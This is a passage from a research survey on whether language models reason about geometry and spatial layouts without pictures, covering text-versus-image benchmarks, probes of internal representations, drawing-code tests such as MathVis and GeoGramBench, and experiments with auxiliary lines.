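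Models still lose points when they read a problem from an image instead of text. In *VisTIRA* (2026), GPT-5 solved 79.9% of 5,000 problems as text and 73.9% as images, while two small Qwen3-VL models lost only one or two points. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) found the same kind of gap in newer models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4, particularly on graduate-level science questions. If models lose several points just by reading the same words from an image, they may well lose more when they have to read a diagram. When *GSM8K-V* (2025) turned grade-school word problems into pictures, scores fell much more sharply, even though 20 of its 24 models had scored above 90% on the text.

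Scores fell when Xu and colleagues added pictures to the words, and rose when the *MathSight* team took figures away. Adding a picture should make no difference if the words already contain everything in it, so the pictures seem to have distracted the models, at least in those tests. In the syllogism experiment, the pictures repeated the sentences and scores hardly changed, so redundancy may be enough to explain that result.

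Whether a model does better with words or a picture can vary from problem to problem. *MIRROR* (2026) describes a training method that poses the same geometry problem mainly in text, mainly as an image, or with both, and uses reasoning from one version to teach the model to handle another. In one example, the method uses the text version to teach the image version, because the text spares the model a difficult piece of reading. In another, it does the reverse. An average over many problems can hide this variation.

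Neither explanation for why models do better with words supports the idea that they need pictures. That idea would be doubtful if models regularly reached, from words alone, the conclusions that people reach by looking. But a high score on a text version is evidence of this only if the model still has to work out the conclusion itself.

### Text that gives the conclusion away

Someone who writes a text version while looking at the figure can easily include the conclusion. For example, a natural way to describe a picture of Burnham's two tetrahedra after gluing is "a solid with a square base and four triangular sides", which already includes the number of faces the question asks for. Burnham's own prompt described only the two pieces and where to glue them.

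The false proof that every triangle is isosceles gives a less obvious example. Here is a fair text version:

1. In triangle ABC, the side AB is longer than AC.
2. The bisector of angle A meets the perpendicular bisector of BC at O.
3. Perpendiculars from O meet the lines AB and AC at F and E.

A writer with an accurate figure might add, as ordinary description, that F lies between A and B, while E lies beyond C. The false proof gets this fact wrong, so a model that reads the added sentence can avoid the mistake without working out the positions of the points.

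The extra sentence follows from the others. Since AF and AE both equal (AB + AC)/2, F must fall short of B, and E must fall past C. If deleting a sentence from a text version doesn't change which figures fit the description, the sentence is a consequence that the writer read off the figure, and we have to ask whether the solver was supposed to find it. Not every such sentence spoils the problem, but some state an inference that the experiment was meant to test. Larkin and Simon's program had to add 78 facts of this kind to a short geometry proof, so a writer has many opportunities to include one.

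People may not notice when they do this because, as Avigad and colleagues found, it isn't obvious which facts a reader may take from a figure. Singh and colleagues cite a related complaint in *VisuLogic* (2025), that models can solve existing visual benchmarks from text descriptions alone. Such a benchmark may seem to show that a model sees well when the description already contains the facts the model would otherwise have to find in the picture.

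One remedy is to produce the words and the picture from the same data, so that nobody has to describe the picture. *NoReGeo* uses coordinates, and Singh and colleagues use code that draws shapes. Coordinates determine whether three points are on a line without stating it, but they are also exact numbers, which a solver can calculate with more easily than positions read off a grid. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the two versions may be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent. A model could therefore do better with the coordinates because they suit algebra, even if the text doesn't reveal the answer.

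## Whether models form a picture of what they read

The hypothesis's central claim is that a model reading text forms no usable internal picture of what the text describes. Scores alone can't show whether this is true, because a model may form a good picture and reason badly from it, or form none and still calculate the answer. Singh and colleagues therefore combined a counting task with measurements of the vectors inside the models.

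### Counting shapes from lines of code

Their software scatters up to eight shapes over a canvas and turns each one by a random angle. Every shape is either a rectangle or a trapezium (here, a four-sided figure with only one pair of parallel sides). Each scene exists both as an image and as the short Python program that draws it. In the program, each side has its own line of code, which gives the coordinates of the side's two ends, and the lines are in random order. Eight shapes have 32 sides, so the four sides of one shape may be far apart in the list. A model has to count the rectangles and the trapeziums, and it scores a point only if both numbers are right.

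One of the examples has a single shape:

| Segment | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (54.5, 0) | (59, 55) |
| 2 | (4.5, 0) | (54.5, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 55) | (4.5, 0) |
| 4 | (59, 55) | (0, 55) |

We can identify it by hand in three steps:

1. Group the segments by their shared ends. Segment 1 ends at (59, 55), where segment 4 starts. Segment 4 leads to segment 3, segment 3 to segment 2, and segment 2 back to the start of segment 1. The four segments form one closed shape.
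2. Subtract each start from its end to get a direction. Segments 1 and 3 have directions (4.5, 55) and (4.5, −55). Segments 2 and 4 have directions (50, 0) and (−59, 0).
3. Test opposite sides. Directions (a, b) and (c, d) are parallel if ad − bc = 0. For segments 2 and 4, this gives 50 × 0 − 0 × (−59) = 0, so they are parallel. For segments 1 and 3, it gives 4.5 × (−55) − 55 × 4.5 = −495, so they are not. The shape is a trapezium.

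In another example, the sides have directions (61.94, 2.76), (−3.25, 72.93), (−61.94, −2.76) and (3.25, −72.93). Both pairs of opposite sides are parallel, so the shape must be a rectangle.

Anyone who looks at the image can skip these steps. Which segments join up is a co-exact fact. Whether two sides are parallel is an exact fact, which can be hard to judge by eye when the sloping sides lean less than 5° from the vertical, as in the trapezium above. But the task offers only two kinds of shape, and they usually differ enough to tell apart by looking.

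To find out what training on images adds, Singh and colleagues compared vision-language models with the text-only models they were built from, pairing Qwen2.5-VL with Qwen2.5 and Pixtral with Mistral NeMo. The models answered directly with no examples, directly after seeing three solved examples, and with a chain of thought after seeing the same three examples.

The vision-language models did far better with the image than any model did with the code. The vision-language models and their text-only parents scored about the same with the code in all three conditions. Singh and colleagues show these scores only in graphs. They also tried LLaVA, an older vision-language model, but dropped it because it got only 6% of the scenes right even from the image. It scored 7% from the code, and its text-only parent scored 9%.

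With chain of thought, the largest Qwen model became much better at counting the shapes, apparently by following the segments round each closed loop, but not at telling rectangles from trapeziums. So these models could often group the segments into shapes but failed at the part that needs a direction or an angle. They failed to calculate as well as to visualize, since testing whether sides are parallel takes one line of arithmetic.

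The two Qwen models have up to 72 billion parameters and the other two have 12 billion, and all four are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model might well do the arithmetic for all 32 segments correctly, but that would not show that it had formed a picture, just as Gemini's correct coordinates for Burnham's tetrahedra did not show that it saw a pyramid.

### Looking for the picture inside the model

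A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict a fact about the input. If a very simple probe succeeds, the vectors contain the fact in a form that is easy to extract.

Singh and colleagues used 12,000 scenes and six layers of each model. At each layer they averaged the vectors for the whole program and trained one probe to predict the number of rectangles, from 0 to 8, and another to predict the number of trapeziums. As a control, they trained the same probes on a model with random weights. Even if a model forms no picture of the scene, a probe might do fairly well by using surface clues such as program length, since longer programs draw more shapes. The random model's vectors would also reflect those clues.

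They also tested whether the vectors for the code resemble those for the picture. For the pictures, they used DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. They fitted two linear maps, one for the code vectors and one for the picture vectors, to place each program close to its own picture. In batches of 256 new scenes, they counted how often the picture nearest to a program was the right one, which would happen by chance 1 time in 256.

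Both kinds of probe did much better than the control, and did best in the middle layers. But the vectors of the vision-language models typically did no better than those of their text-only parents. The pattern was the same with a different image encoder, and with photographs and captions instead of shapes and code. So the models had learned some visual structure from text, and training on images had not added to it. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also finds that spatial information peaks in the middle layers of language models and drops sharply towards the layers that produce the next word.

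A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it, and even its presence can be doubtful. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that probes could recover the real locations of places from the vectors that Meta's Llama-2 produces for their names. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeats the test for places in New York City, where a probe on the smaller model explained about 22% of the variation in location. A score that low could come from a map of the city or from clues in the words themselves, such as a borough's name in the name of a library. Gurnee and Tegmark had tried to guard against a similar problem by testing on whole regions left out of the probe's training.

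### Training a model on its own view of the image

Since Singh and colleagues found no gain from ordinary image training, they tried to produce one directly, with a method called self-distillation:

1. They made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. The "teacher" received the image of a scene, and the "student" received only the code.
2. They recorded the vector that each copy produced, at every layer, at the point where its answer would begin.
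3. They adjusted the student to bring its vectors closer to the teacher's, and left the teacher unchanged.

Neither copy received a question or the correct counts during this training, and no scene had more than four shapes. Afterwards the student usually did better on the code than either the original vision-language model or its text-only parent, even on scenes with five to eight shapes. The gains were modest when the prompt included solved examples. The student's scores fell slightly on other tests, from 72.5% to 70.1% on a broad knowledge test and from 60.3% to 59.1% on common-sense questions.

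This is evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis, that a model that takes in only text couldn't have such a representation at all. The student had the same architecture as before and still learned to get more out of the code, but it is less clear that it learned to form a picture. The teacher's vectors must contain something close to the counts, or the teacher couldn't answer questions about the image, so the student may have learned to produce the counts without the layout. The student had also been trained on many programs of this kind, and the other models had not. Training another copy on the same programs without the teacher's vectors would help to separate these explanations.

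### Geometry problems with the figure as code

Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoGramBench*, moved from counting shapes to solving geometry problems. They collected 500 problems whose figures come as drawing code, mostly in Asymptote, a language for technical drawings. The model reads the problem and the code but never sees the figure. Luo and colleagues sorted the problems into three levels: one or two basic shapes, several shapes in combination, and figures that involve solids, folding, rotation or repeated construction. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

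| Model | Basic shapes (102 problems) | Combinations (279) | Solids, folding and similar (119) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.4 | 84.6 | 39.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 89.1 | 79.1 | 49.1 | 74.0 |
| o1 | 85.9 | 76.1 | 44.7 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7 | 75.1 | 40.9 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 21.4 | 4.5 | 21.4 |

None of the 19 models reached 50% at the hardest level. Luo and colleagues take the drop in accuracy as a sign that models are bad at building a complete figure from code. They report that accuracy on problems with code depended on how complicated the figure was and hardly at all on how difficult the reasoning was. But they sorted the problems into levels with help from GPT-4o, and their prompt told it to consider how much effort the solution took as well as what the drawing contained. The problems at the hardest level therefore probably have both more complicated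 figures and harder solutions. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

Luo and colleagues also compare problems that include drawing code with problems that don't. On the problems with code, DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.5 points lower in the 2024 AIME, an American math contest, and 10.9 points lower in a set called MATH-500. The AIME comparison has 5 problems with code and 25 without, so each problem with code is worth 20 points. The MATH-500 comparison has 42 with code and 458 without. The problems with code are all geometry, while the others cover the rest of school mathematics, so the lower scores may mean only that the geometry problems were harder, for people as well as for models.

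In one experiment they did hold the problems fixed, rewriting the code of 47 of them in a different drawing language. The score of QwQ-32B, the model they tested, changed by less than a percentage point, which suggests that the models' trouble isn't with the syntax of Asymptote.

Drawing code can also reveal the answer. In one problem, F divides the side AC of a triangle so that AF is half of FC, G is the midpoint of BF, and the line AG meets BC at E. The task is to find EC/BE. Since F = (2A + C)/3, we have G = A/3 + B/2 + C/6, and so E = (3B + C)/4 and the answer is 3. The original code put B, E and C at −1, 0 and 3 along a horizontal line, so a model could get the answer from these coordinates without any geometry.

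Luo and colleagues fixed this by moving C to 4 and shifting F. The correct answer is still 3, but the ratio in the new drawing is 4, and F no longer divides AC as the problem requires. A model that formed an accurate picture from this code and relied on it would get the wrong answer. In problems like this one, a solver scores better on the benchmark by ignoring the figure and working from the text, as Euclid would have done with a ratio.

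After reading many of the models' solutions, Luo and colleagues also noted that models preferred coordinates to geometric arguments, confused clockwise with anticlockwise, and rarely added extra lines to a figure. The hypothesis predicts the lack of extra lines. But this observation comes from hand-picked examples, and they did not count how often models left such lines out or how often people would have drawn them.

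### Topology in words

Few tests pose topological questions purely in words. Vira (2025), in a preview of *Visual Geometry Bench*, describes seven tasks that people would normally solve by visualising, two of them topological. In one of the topological tasks, curves divide a square into regions. The model is told only which region each corner belongs to, and has to say which sides of the square a boundary must connect.

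If the top-left corner is in region 2 and the other three are in region 1, the labels change along the top and left sides, so a boundary must cross both sides and run between them, cutting off the corner. If the labels alternate 1, 2, 1, 2 around the square, they change along all four sides. The boundaries could then cut off either pair of opposite corners, and the labels don't determine which. A sketch makes this obvious, but checking a short list of cases also establishes it.

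Vira's preview covers only 36 questions, only eight of them topological, and two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. One published example shows how wording can create an apparent failure of spatial reasoning. A square is repeatedly cut in half, and the model has to find the neighbours of one piece. The prompt gives the direction of the cuts as "x → y → x (repeating)". The answer key uses the sequence x, y, x, x, y, x and so on, but both models alternated x and y. They gave the same five neighbours, which differ from the key.

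Their answer is completely correct if the directions alternate. In its written solution, Gemini turned the label of each piece into a range of x and a range of y, then compared the ranges. This is the coordinate method again, which is reliable when the solver knows what to compare.

### Spatial structure from text alone

The probes detected some visual structure in text-only models, and other researchers have found more. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) had Qwen3, which they describe as trained only on text, continue photograph captions. In some prompts they told it to imagine seeing the scene. They then compared the model's vectors with DINOv2's vectors for the photographs by checking whether each caption had the same nearest neighbours as its photograph.

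The instruction to "see" brought the two closer together. Without it, the nearest neighbours of a caption naming a fried-rice dish included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea, apparently because the model had written about places. When told to "see", the model wrote about rice, omelette and shrimp, and the neighbours were other foods. Adding random visual words to the captions made the match worse, so the descriptions had to suit the scene. The instruction also raised the model's score from 64.8% to 67.1% on yes-or-no questions about pictures it knew only from captions.

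But two photographs of food count as neighbours regardless of where the food is on the plate. The experiment shows that models learn what things look like from text, and gives little evidence about whether they keep track of where things are.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested whether models can infer a spatial layout from text. They assigned 16 or 25 common words to random places on a square grid, then generated a long list by stepping from each word to a neighbouring one, without mentioning the grid. As the list grew, the vectors for neighbouring words became more alike in four open models, and distances between vectors came to match distances on the grid.

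The models mostly couldn't use the map that the probes had found. Lepori and colleagues followed the list with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two places below it, and tested the models on a new word. On the smaller grid, the open models got about 40% right, and they did worse on most other versions. When the prompt instead stated every word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so those models could learn the rule.

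GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can reason at length before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models also got almost everything right when the prompt described the layout explicitly. Geometry problems, including Burnham's, usually give more information about the layout than a random walk does, so the grid experiment is more like a problem where the solver must discover the layout than a typical textbook problem.

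### Removing the spatial information

If a model uses a representation, damaging it should hurt the model's answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tried this on ten versions of models trained on images. For each one, they subtracted the average image vector from the average text vector and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction v that separates text from images. While the model answered questions in words, they replaced each vector h with h − (h · v)v, which removes the part of h that lies along v. In some models they removed only a portion of it.

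When Zhang and colleagues removed this direction at a single layer of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images in one shared vocabulary, accuracy on questions about following directions fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6 points. Removing random directions did not have this effect. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the model's spatial answers depended on the removed direction.

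The result is mostly compatible with Singh and colleagues' finding that training on images made no difference to how Qwen handled text. When Zhang and colleagues removed a direction taken from Qwen2.5-VL from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, performance fell 18.5 points more on spatial tasks than on control tasks. So the text-only model already relied on something similar, and image training only strengthened that reliance. For Chameleon, they conclude that image training introduced the dependence, because removing Chameleon's direction from the text-only LLaMA-7B had almost no effect. That comparison is weaker, since a direction computed in one model may not mean anything in another unless they share weights.

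Zhang and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't show the model constructing an image-like scene. Long tracking tasks with no spatial content depended partly on the same direction. Part of what they removed may therefore be a general ability to update a situation step by step, which problems about spatial directions also require.

Other comparisons of text-only models with their vision-trained versions have found small or no differences on text questions. On a benchmark of spatial descriptions, *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) reports 45.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 42.6% for its text-only parent. For a smaller pair, the scores were 42.1% and 37.9%. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) also finds an advantage for vision-trained models when a text describes someone turning on the spot. But *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026)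 finds no advantage for Qwen3-VL-32B over Qwen3-32B on spatial puzzles, and the vision-language model's score fell to 2.8% when it also received pictures of the puzzles. If image training gives models a better internal picture, it has so far raised scores by a few points at most in models built this way.

### Mental rotation and imagery

Psychologists have long tested mental imagery by asking people to rotate objects in their heads. Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, used a test that shows a stack of cubes and three others, and asks which of the three is not a rotation of the first. GPT-5.2 got 50% right, compared with about 79% for people and 33% for guessing.

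Hayashi and Hirata then gave the model a tool that could turn each stack and show the result. The model scored between 50% and 62.5% over ten runs with this tool. It inspected the stacks from several sides but never turned one until it matched another. When one command could put all the stacks in the same position, the score rose as high as 97.5%. So the model could compare pictures that were already lined up but failed to plan the turns that would line them up. This is a weakness in altering a picture, but because the problem came as images, misreading them may have contributed.

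McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, avoided this difficulty by giving the instructions only in words. In one item, the solver imagines a capital D, turns it 90 degrees to the left, and attaches a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. Psychologists had long taken this kind of task as evidence that people think in pictures. McCarty and Morales took 12 items from a 1989 experiment and wrote 48 new ones, which couldn't have been in the models' training data. A hundred people heard the instructions and answered without drawing. Raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 by how well it described the intended picture.

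People averaged 2.85, GPT-5 averaged 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.65. The open models all did worse than people. Qwen 3 scored 1.58 and its vision-language version 1.99, a difference that was not statistically significant. Singh and colleagues tested only open models, so failures in their study are poor evidence about the strongest models.

The stronger models seem to have worked the shapes out gradually. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 averaged 2.04, well below people, and its score rose with each increase in reasoning. This is consistent with the model describing the figure in words and updating the description after each instruction. Some people may do the same, since the one participant who reported no mental imagery had the fifth-highest score of the hundred.

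So a model with a poor internal picture, or none, can still reach some conclusions that people reach by visualising. But these conclusions don't require a precise picture. An umbrella is still recognisable if its handle is a little off-centre, while a small error in an angle would change the number of faces on Burnham's solid.

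## Letting models draw

If models struggle with some problems because they have no picture, they should do better once they can make one. Researchers have tried three ways of letting them:

1. The model writes drawing code, software runs it, and the model receives the finished picture as a new input.
2. The model generates a picture itself between two steps of its written reasoning, and then reads it. In one task from *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), for example, a model redraws a solid-geometry figure with auxiliary lines in another colour and then answers from both pictures.
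3. In the middle of its text, the model produces vectors like those an image encoder would supply, and reasons on from them. Nobody has to turn these vectors into a visible picture. *Latent Sketchpad* (2025) describes a way to add this ability to existing vision-language models.

Drawing code can place points and lines exactly, but the model has to plan the figure before seeing any of it. Generating a picture takes less planning, but according to *MetaReason* (2026), image generators still lack the precision that geometry requires. If a line that should touch a circle misses it by a few pixels, the picture no longer matches the problem.

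### Whether models can draw

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MathVis*, tested drawing code on 512 tasks from 27 subfields of mathematics, including topology and differential geometry. Each task describes some mathematics and asks for a figure of it in TikZ or SVG. The team started with 8,114 candidate statements and dropped 7,602, including 5,345 that people could reasonably draw in several ways.

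The prompt bans internet searches and other drawing tools, and the model gets a single reply, so it never sees the figure its code produces. A person drawing under these rules would have to keep their eyes closed. Each model tried every task three times. These are the results, in per cent, for the three best models and the weakest of the 16 entries:

| Model | Code produced a figure | Passed, first attempt | Passed at least once in three | Passed all three |
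|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4 | 31.25 | 38.3 | 24.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.1 | 26.56 | 29.3 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.1 | 22.85 | 27.3 | 15.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.6 | 10.35 | 12.3 | 6.1 |

GPT-6 Astra could draw some of the figures fairly reliably and almost never managed most of the others. It passed at least once in three attempts on 38% of tasks, and all three times on 24%. If every attempt at every task had the same 31% chance of passing, those results would have been about 67% and 3%.

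The low pass rates depend partly on the grading. One task asks for a figure illustrating Rouché's theorem. The theorem is about functions of a complex number z, which we can treat as a point in the plane. Suppose two such functions, f and g, have no breaks or sharp irregularities (polynomials qualify), and f(z) is further from 0 than g(z) at every point z of a closed loop. Then f and f + g have the same number of zeros inside the loop, if we count repeated zeros separately.

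The task uses f(z) = z³, g(z) = z + 1 and the circle of radius 2 around 0. On this circle, z³ is at distance 8 from 0 and z + 1 is at distance at most 3, so the theorem applies. Since z³ has a triple zero at 0, z³ + z + 1 has three zeros inside the circle.

A good figure makes this easy to see. As z travels once around its circle, z³ travels three times around a circle of radius 8. The point z³ + z + 1 is never more than 3 away from z³, so it can't reach 0 and must also circle 0 three times. Wei and colleagues mention a popular comparison to a person walking a dog around a tree. If the leash is always shorter than the person's distance from the tree, the dog circles the tree as many times as the person does.

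To pass, a figure must meet five mathematical conditions:

1. The loop is the circle of radius 2 around 0.
2. The figure shows and labels both curves, the one for z³ and the one for z³ + z + 1.
3. It includes the inequality 3 < 8.
4. It marks the three zeros or shows that the second curve winds round three times.
5. It states the conclusion.

The figure must also earn full marks on four points of presentation, such as clear labels, and the code must run. The model doesn't see this checklist. The prompt only asks for an illustration of the theorem, but a figure with both curves in the right place still fails if it leaves out the inequality.

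Requiring a figure to meet every criterion at once lowers the score a good deal. A model that met each of the five mathematical conditions 79% of the time, independently, would meet all five only 31% of the time. The presentation marks seem to matter less. In the Rouché task, a figure earns them only after meeting all the mathematical conditions. If the same rule holds throughout, the published averages imply that only about 1% of GPT-6 Astra's figures were mathematically right but imperfectly presented, and about 63% broke or omitted some of the required mathematics.

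The archived failures include errors as well as omissions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol drew the wrong loop, misdrew the two curves and didn't show the three zeros. But it lost no marks for the inequality or the conclusion, so its mathematics was apparently right. Claude Fable 5 also misdrew the curves, even when it worked as an agent with tools.

*MathVis* asks models to draw known results, so they have nothing to solve. *Solving Is Not Drawing* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 954 geometry contest problems that make sense without a figure. Each comes with a solution and a human-written Asymptote figure. Five models had to write Asymptote code for each problem, once from the problem alone and once with the full solution as well.

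On average, only 36.14% of the programs ran, with 35.9% running when the models had the solution and 36.4% when they didn't. A language model compared the resulting figures with the originals and gave them an average mark of 46.58 out of 100, or 45.0 with the solution and 48.2 without it. All five models got lower marks when they had the solution, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in constructing the figure. But a solution often adds lines to a figure, which gives a model more to get wrong.

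The 36% mostly reflects the models' programming ability. Even the weakest model in *MathVis* produced a figure 72% of the time when it could choose TikZ or SVG, so these models may know Asymptote less well. Peng and colleagues also tested smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, and generated one drawing per problem in each condition. The mark depends on how closely a figure resembles one original, so a correct figure with different auxiliary lines can score badly.

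They also did not compare solving and drawing on the same problems. For solving, they quote published scores on the 2025 AIME, which also covers algebra and number theory, and some of those scores are for other models in the same families. The models very probably solve more of these problems than they can draw, but how many more is unknown.

### Whether drawing improves answers

A model that draws badly might still benefit from drawing, just as people learn from rough sketches. *Visual Sketchpad* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early system for testing this. The model received a geometry figure and the code that produced it. It planned a change in writing, such as adding a line through one point parallel to a side, and edited the code to match. Software ran the edited code and returned the new figure, and the model then either planned another change or answered.

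GPT-4o's score on geometry problems rose from 62.5% to 66.7%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 37.5% to 45.8%. All four scores are multiples of 1/24, so the test may have had only 24 or 48 problems, in which case GPT-4o gained one or two correct answers.

The gains were larger in other subjects. GPT-4o went from 25.0% to 66.3% on finding the maximum flow through a network whose links have limited capacity. But GPT-4 Turbo fell from 80.5% to 71.5% on deciding whether a function is even or odd. A function is even if f(−x) always equals f(x), and odd if it always equals −f(x). Hu and colleagues say that the models of the time often made mistakes when working out f(−x) by algebra. A stronger model makes fewer such mistakes, so a graph helps it less.

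*VisAidMath* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) had ten models describe in words a useful drawing, such as an auxiliary line, and then solve the problem. GPT-4V solved 45.33% of 1,200 problems this way, and about two percentage points fewer when the researchers supplied a correct drawing. It was weak at this task, since always giving the most common answer would have scored 40.83%. Of 200 correct answers the researchers examined, only 3% depended on a drawing. In 41% the model had simply calculated, and in 33% it had reached the right answer by false reasoning.

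#### Puzzles designed for mental imagery

*MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on five kinds of puzzle that people tend to solve by picturing them. In one, the solver chooses the pieces that fill a shape. In another, based on the game Rush Hour, the solver moves cars out of the way so that a red car can leave a car park. Each puzzle takes one to five steps.

Google's Gemini 3 generally did better reasoning in text than its image-generating version did drawing each stage. In the drawings, cars appeared or vanished, or the car park gained an extra exit, and the next picture started from the mistake. Such errors matter more in a long chain. If each picture had a 90% chance of being right, five in a row would all be right only 59% of the time.

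Zeller and colleagues then replaced the models' own pictures with correct ones. This helped the image-generating models a great deal with filling shapes, but on the two folding puzzles it only brought them level with the models that reasoned in text. On the remaining two puzzles, the image-generating models still couldn't reliably beat chance. So misdrawing was only part of the problem, and the models often failed to use a correct picture. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which answer only in text, gained more from the correct pictures. This is some support for the idea that a good picture supplies something models lack.

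They also tried image-like internal states. They trained one model to produce these states while solving Rush Hour puzzles, and an otherwise identical copy to reason only in text. With the method from *Latent Sketchpad*, the text-only copy did at least as well at every difficulty level. With Mirage, a similar method, it did at least as well at three of the five levels. Each level had only 30 puzzles, so the differences are a few puzzles at most, but there is no sign that the image-like states helped.

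In the most informative experiment, the models received the Rush Hour puzzles in words, with the exact position, size and direction of every car. People would find this version very tedious, because the cars stand at odd angles and the solver has to calculate whether they collide. Yet Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well on it as five doctoral students, two of whom co-wrote the paper, did on the pictures. The models could therefore do the reasoning, but difficulty reading the layout from a picture held them back. Drawing more pictures doesn't solve that problem, because the model has to read those too.

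#### Reasoning turned into images

Bian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Optical Reasoning* that images can carry reasoning better than text. They mostly took existing solutions, removed the final answers, turned the rest into images, and had models finish the problems from the images. On a set of algebra word problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 68.9% with no solution to read, 73.2% with the solution as text and 81.5% with the solution as a page of illustrated panels.

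Nano Banana 2, a newer Google model, drew the panels. It received the problem as well as the solution, so it may have improved the explanation while illustrating it. Image size also seems to matter surprisingly little. When Bian and colleagues used plain images of the typeset solution, the best score, 79.9%, came from images with about as many pixels as an 86-by-86 square. A paragraph of text is close to illegible at that size, so the gain probably doesn't come only from what the images show. GPT-5.1 scored at most 60.4% with typeset images, compared with 68.1% with text on the same problems.

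Somebody had already found most of these solutions. The experiment tests whether a model can follow reasoning presented as a picture, whereas the hypothesis is about reaching a conclusion by drawing one. The illustrated version of one geometry example also had the key diagonal in the wrong place.

#### Auxiliary lines

The closest test of the hypothesis adds the same auxiliary line to a geometry problem in different forms. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Constructions*, collected 4,334 problems, most of which need extra lines, and recorded the correct lines both as instructions and as drawings. They then tested a model with the original problem and figure, plus different kinds of help:

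| Extra help | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23.68 |
| The auxiliary line in words | 24.24 |
| The auxiliary line drawn on the figure | 23.34 |
| Both | 24.90 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that words can't fully replace the drawing, since the model did best with both. But it did slightly worse with the drawing alone than with neither, and all the scores are within two points of each other. They report a higher score, 25.31%, after redrawing the lines in bold red on 200 problems. They chose those problems because the model had solved them from the words but failed with the drawing. Retesting only failed problems would tend to raise the score even if the red lines made no difference.

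According to the hypothesis, the main difficulty is thinking of the line. Here the researchers supplied the line, and the model still got three-quarters of the problems wrong, so its difficulties must mostly have been elsewhere, perhaps in the reasoning that follows the line. But this was a weak model. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 83% of the problems in the core part of the same collection without help, and Zhao and colleagues didn't report how it would do with the lines.

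They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to suggest its own lines. Whenever it suggested the correct line, the software showed it the matching drawing, which raised its score from 41.17% to 42.97%. But the drawing appeared only after a correct suggestion, so the gain may come from the confirmation that the suggestion was correct.

A model can also describe an auxiliary line in words instead of drawing it. In *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026), researchers at Zhejiang University trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this and compared it with Bagel-Canvas, a larger model that draws its lines. On problems that need extra lines, the model that used words scored 44.6 and Bagel-Canvas 39.9, with partial credit. Over the whole benchmark, the scores were 42.2 and 34.4. In one circle problem, Bagel-Canvas drew a useless line and got the wrong answer, while the other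 model named the two lines that were needed. The two systems started from different models, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap was due to drawing.

The training did use pictures. For each word in a solution, the researchers compared the probability the model gave it with and without the auxiliary lines in the figure. They gave extra weight to the words that the lines made more probable, so the model learned from drawings but could later work without them. Singh and colleagues similarly trained a model that saw only code to imitate one that saw the picture. If this works generally, models may need pictures while they learn geometry but not while they solve problems.

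None of these studies tests one of the strongest models of late 2026 on the same geometry problems with and without a drawing tool. The evidence that drawing doesn't help comes from weaker models, which may be worse at using a drawing.

### From bad drawings to missing pictures

The *MathVis* abstract says that models reason mainly through symbols and rarely rely on diagrams. But Wei and colleagues graded only the finished figures, which don't show how a model reasoned. They acknowledge they did not establish that access to diagrams improves reasoning.

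A bad drawing is weak evidence that a model has no internal picture of the figure, or that it can't reach the conclusions that depend on it. The program that draws the figure may contain a coding error, or the model may know how the parts relate without knowing where to put them on a page. Bernard Morin, who was blind, understood how to turn a sphere inside out but left the drawing to a sighted colleague.

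GPT-5.6 Sol's Rouché figure had the right conclusion next to the wrong curves. If a model regularly solves problems that it can't draw, that counts against the hypothesis, because the model didn't need an accurate drawing to solve them. It doesn't show that the model had no internal picture, or that pictures wouldn't help with the problems it fails to solve. Contest problems are a poor place to look for such failures, since many can be solved with coordinates.

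A further complication is that accurate drawing code contains more information than the picture. To draw an accurate figure for the false proof that every triangle is isosceles, for example, the program has to calculate where each point lies. The model could print those coordinates and find the mistake without looking at the figure. Geometry-solving programs use computed coordinates this way.

A picture should be most useful when the solver doesn't know what to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the correct corners of Burnham's solid but missed the flat base, which a view from below might have made obvious. To test this fairly, researchers could give one copy of a model a tool that plots its coordinates and another copy a tool that only prints them, on problems of this kind. If the copy with the plotting tool got more answers right, the picture would explain the improvement.

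## Geometry programs that work without seeing

Since 1959, computer programs have proved geometry theorems from lists of coordinates that nobody plots. They are the strongest evidence against the hypothesis in plane geometry, because they reach conclusions for which people usually want a figure, and most of them never receive a picture as input.

### A diagram made of numbers

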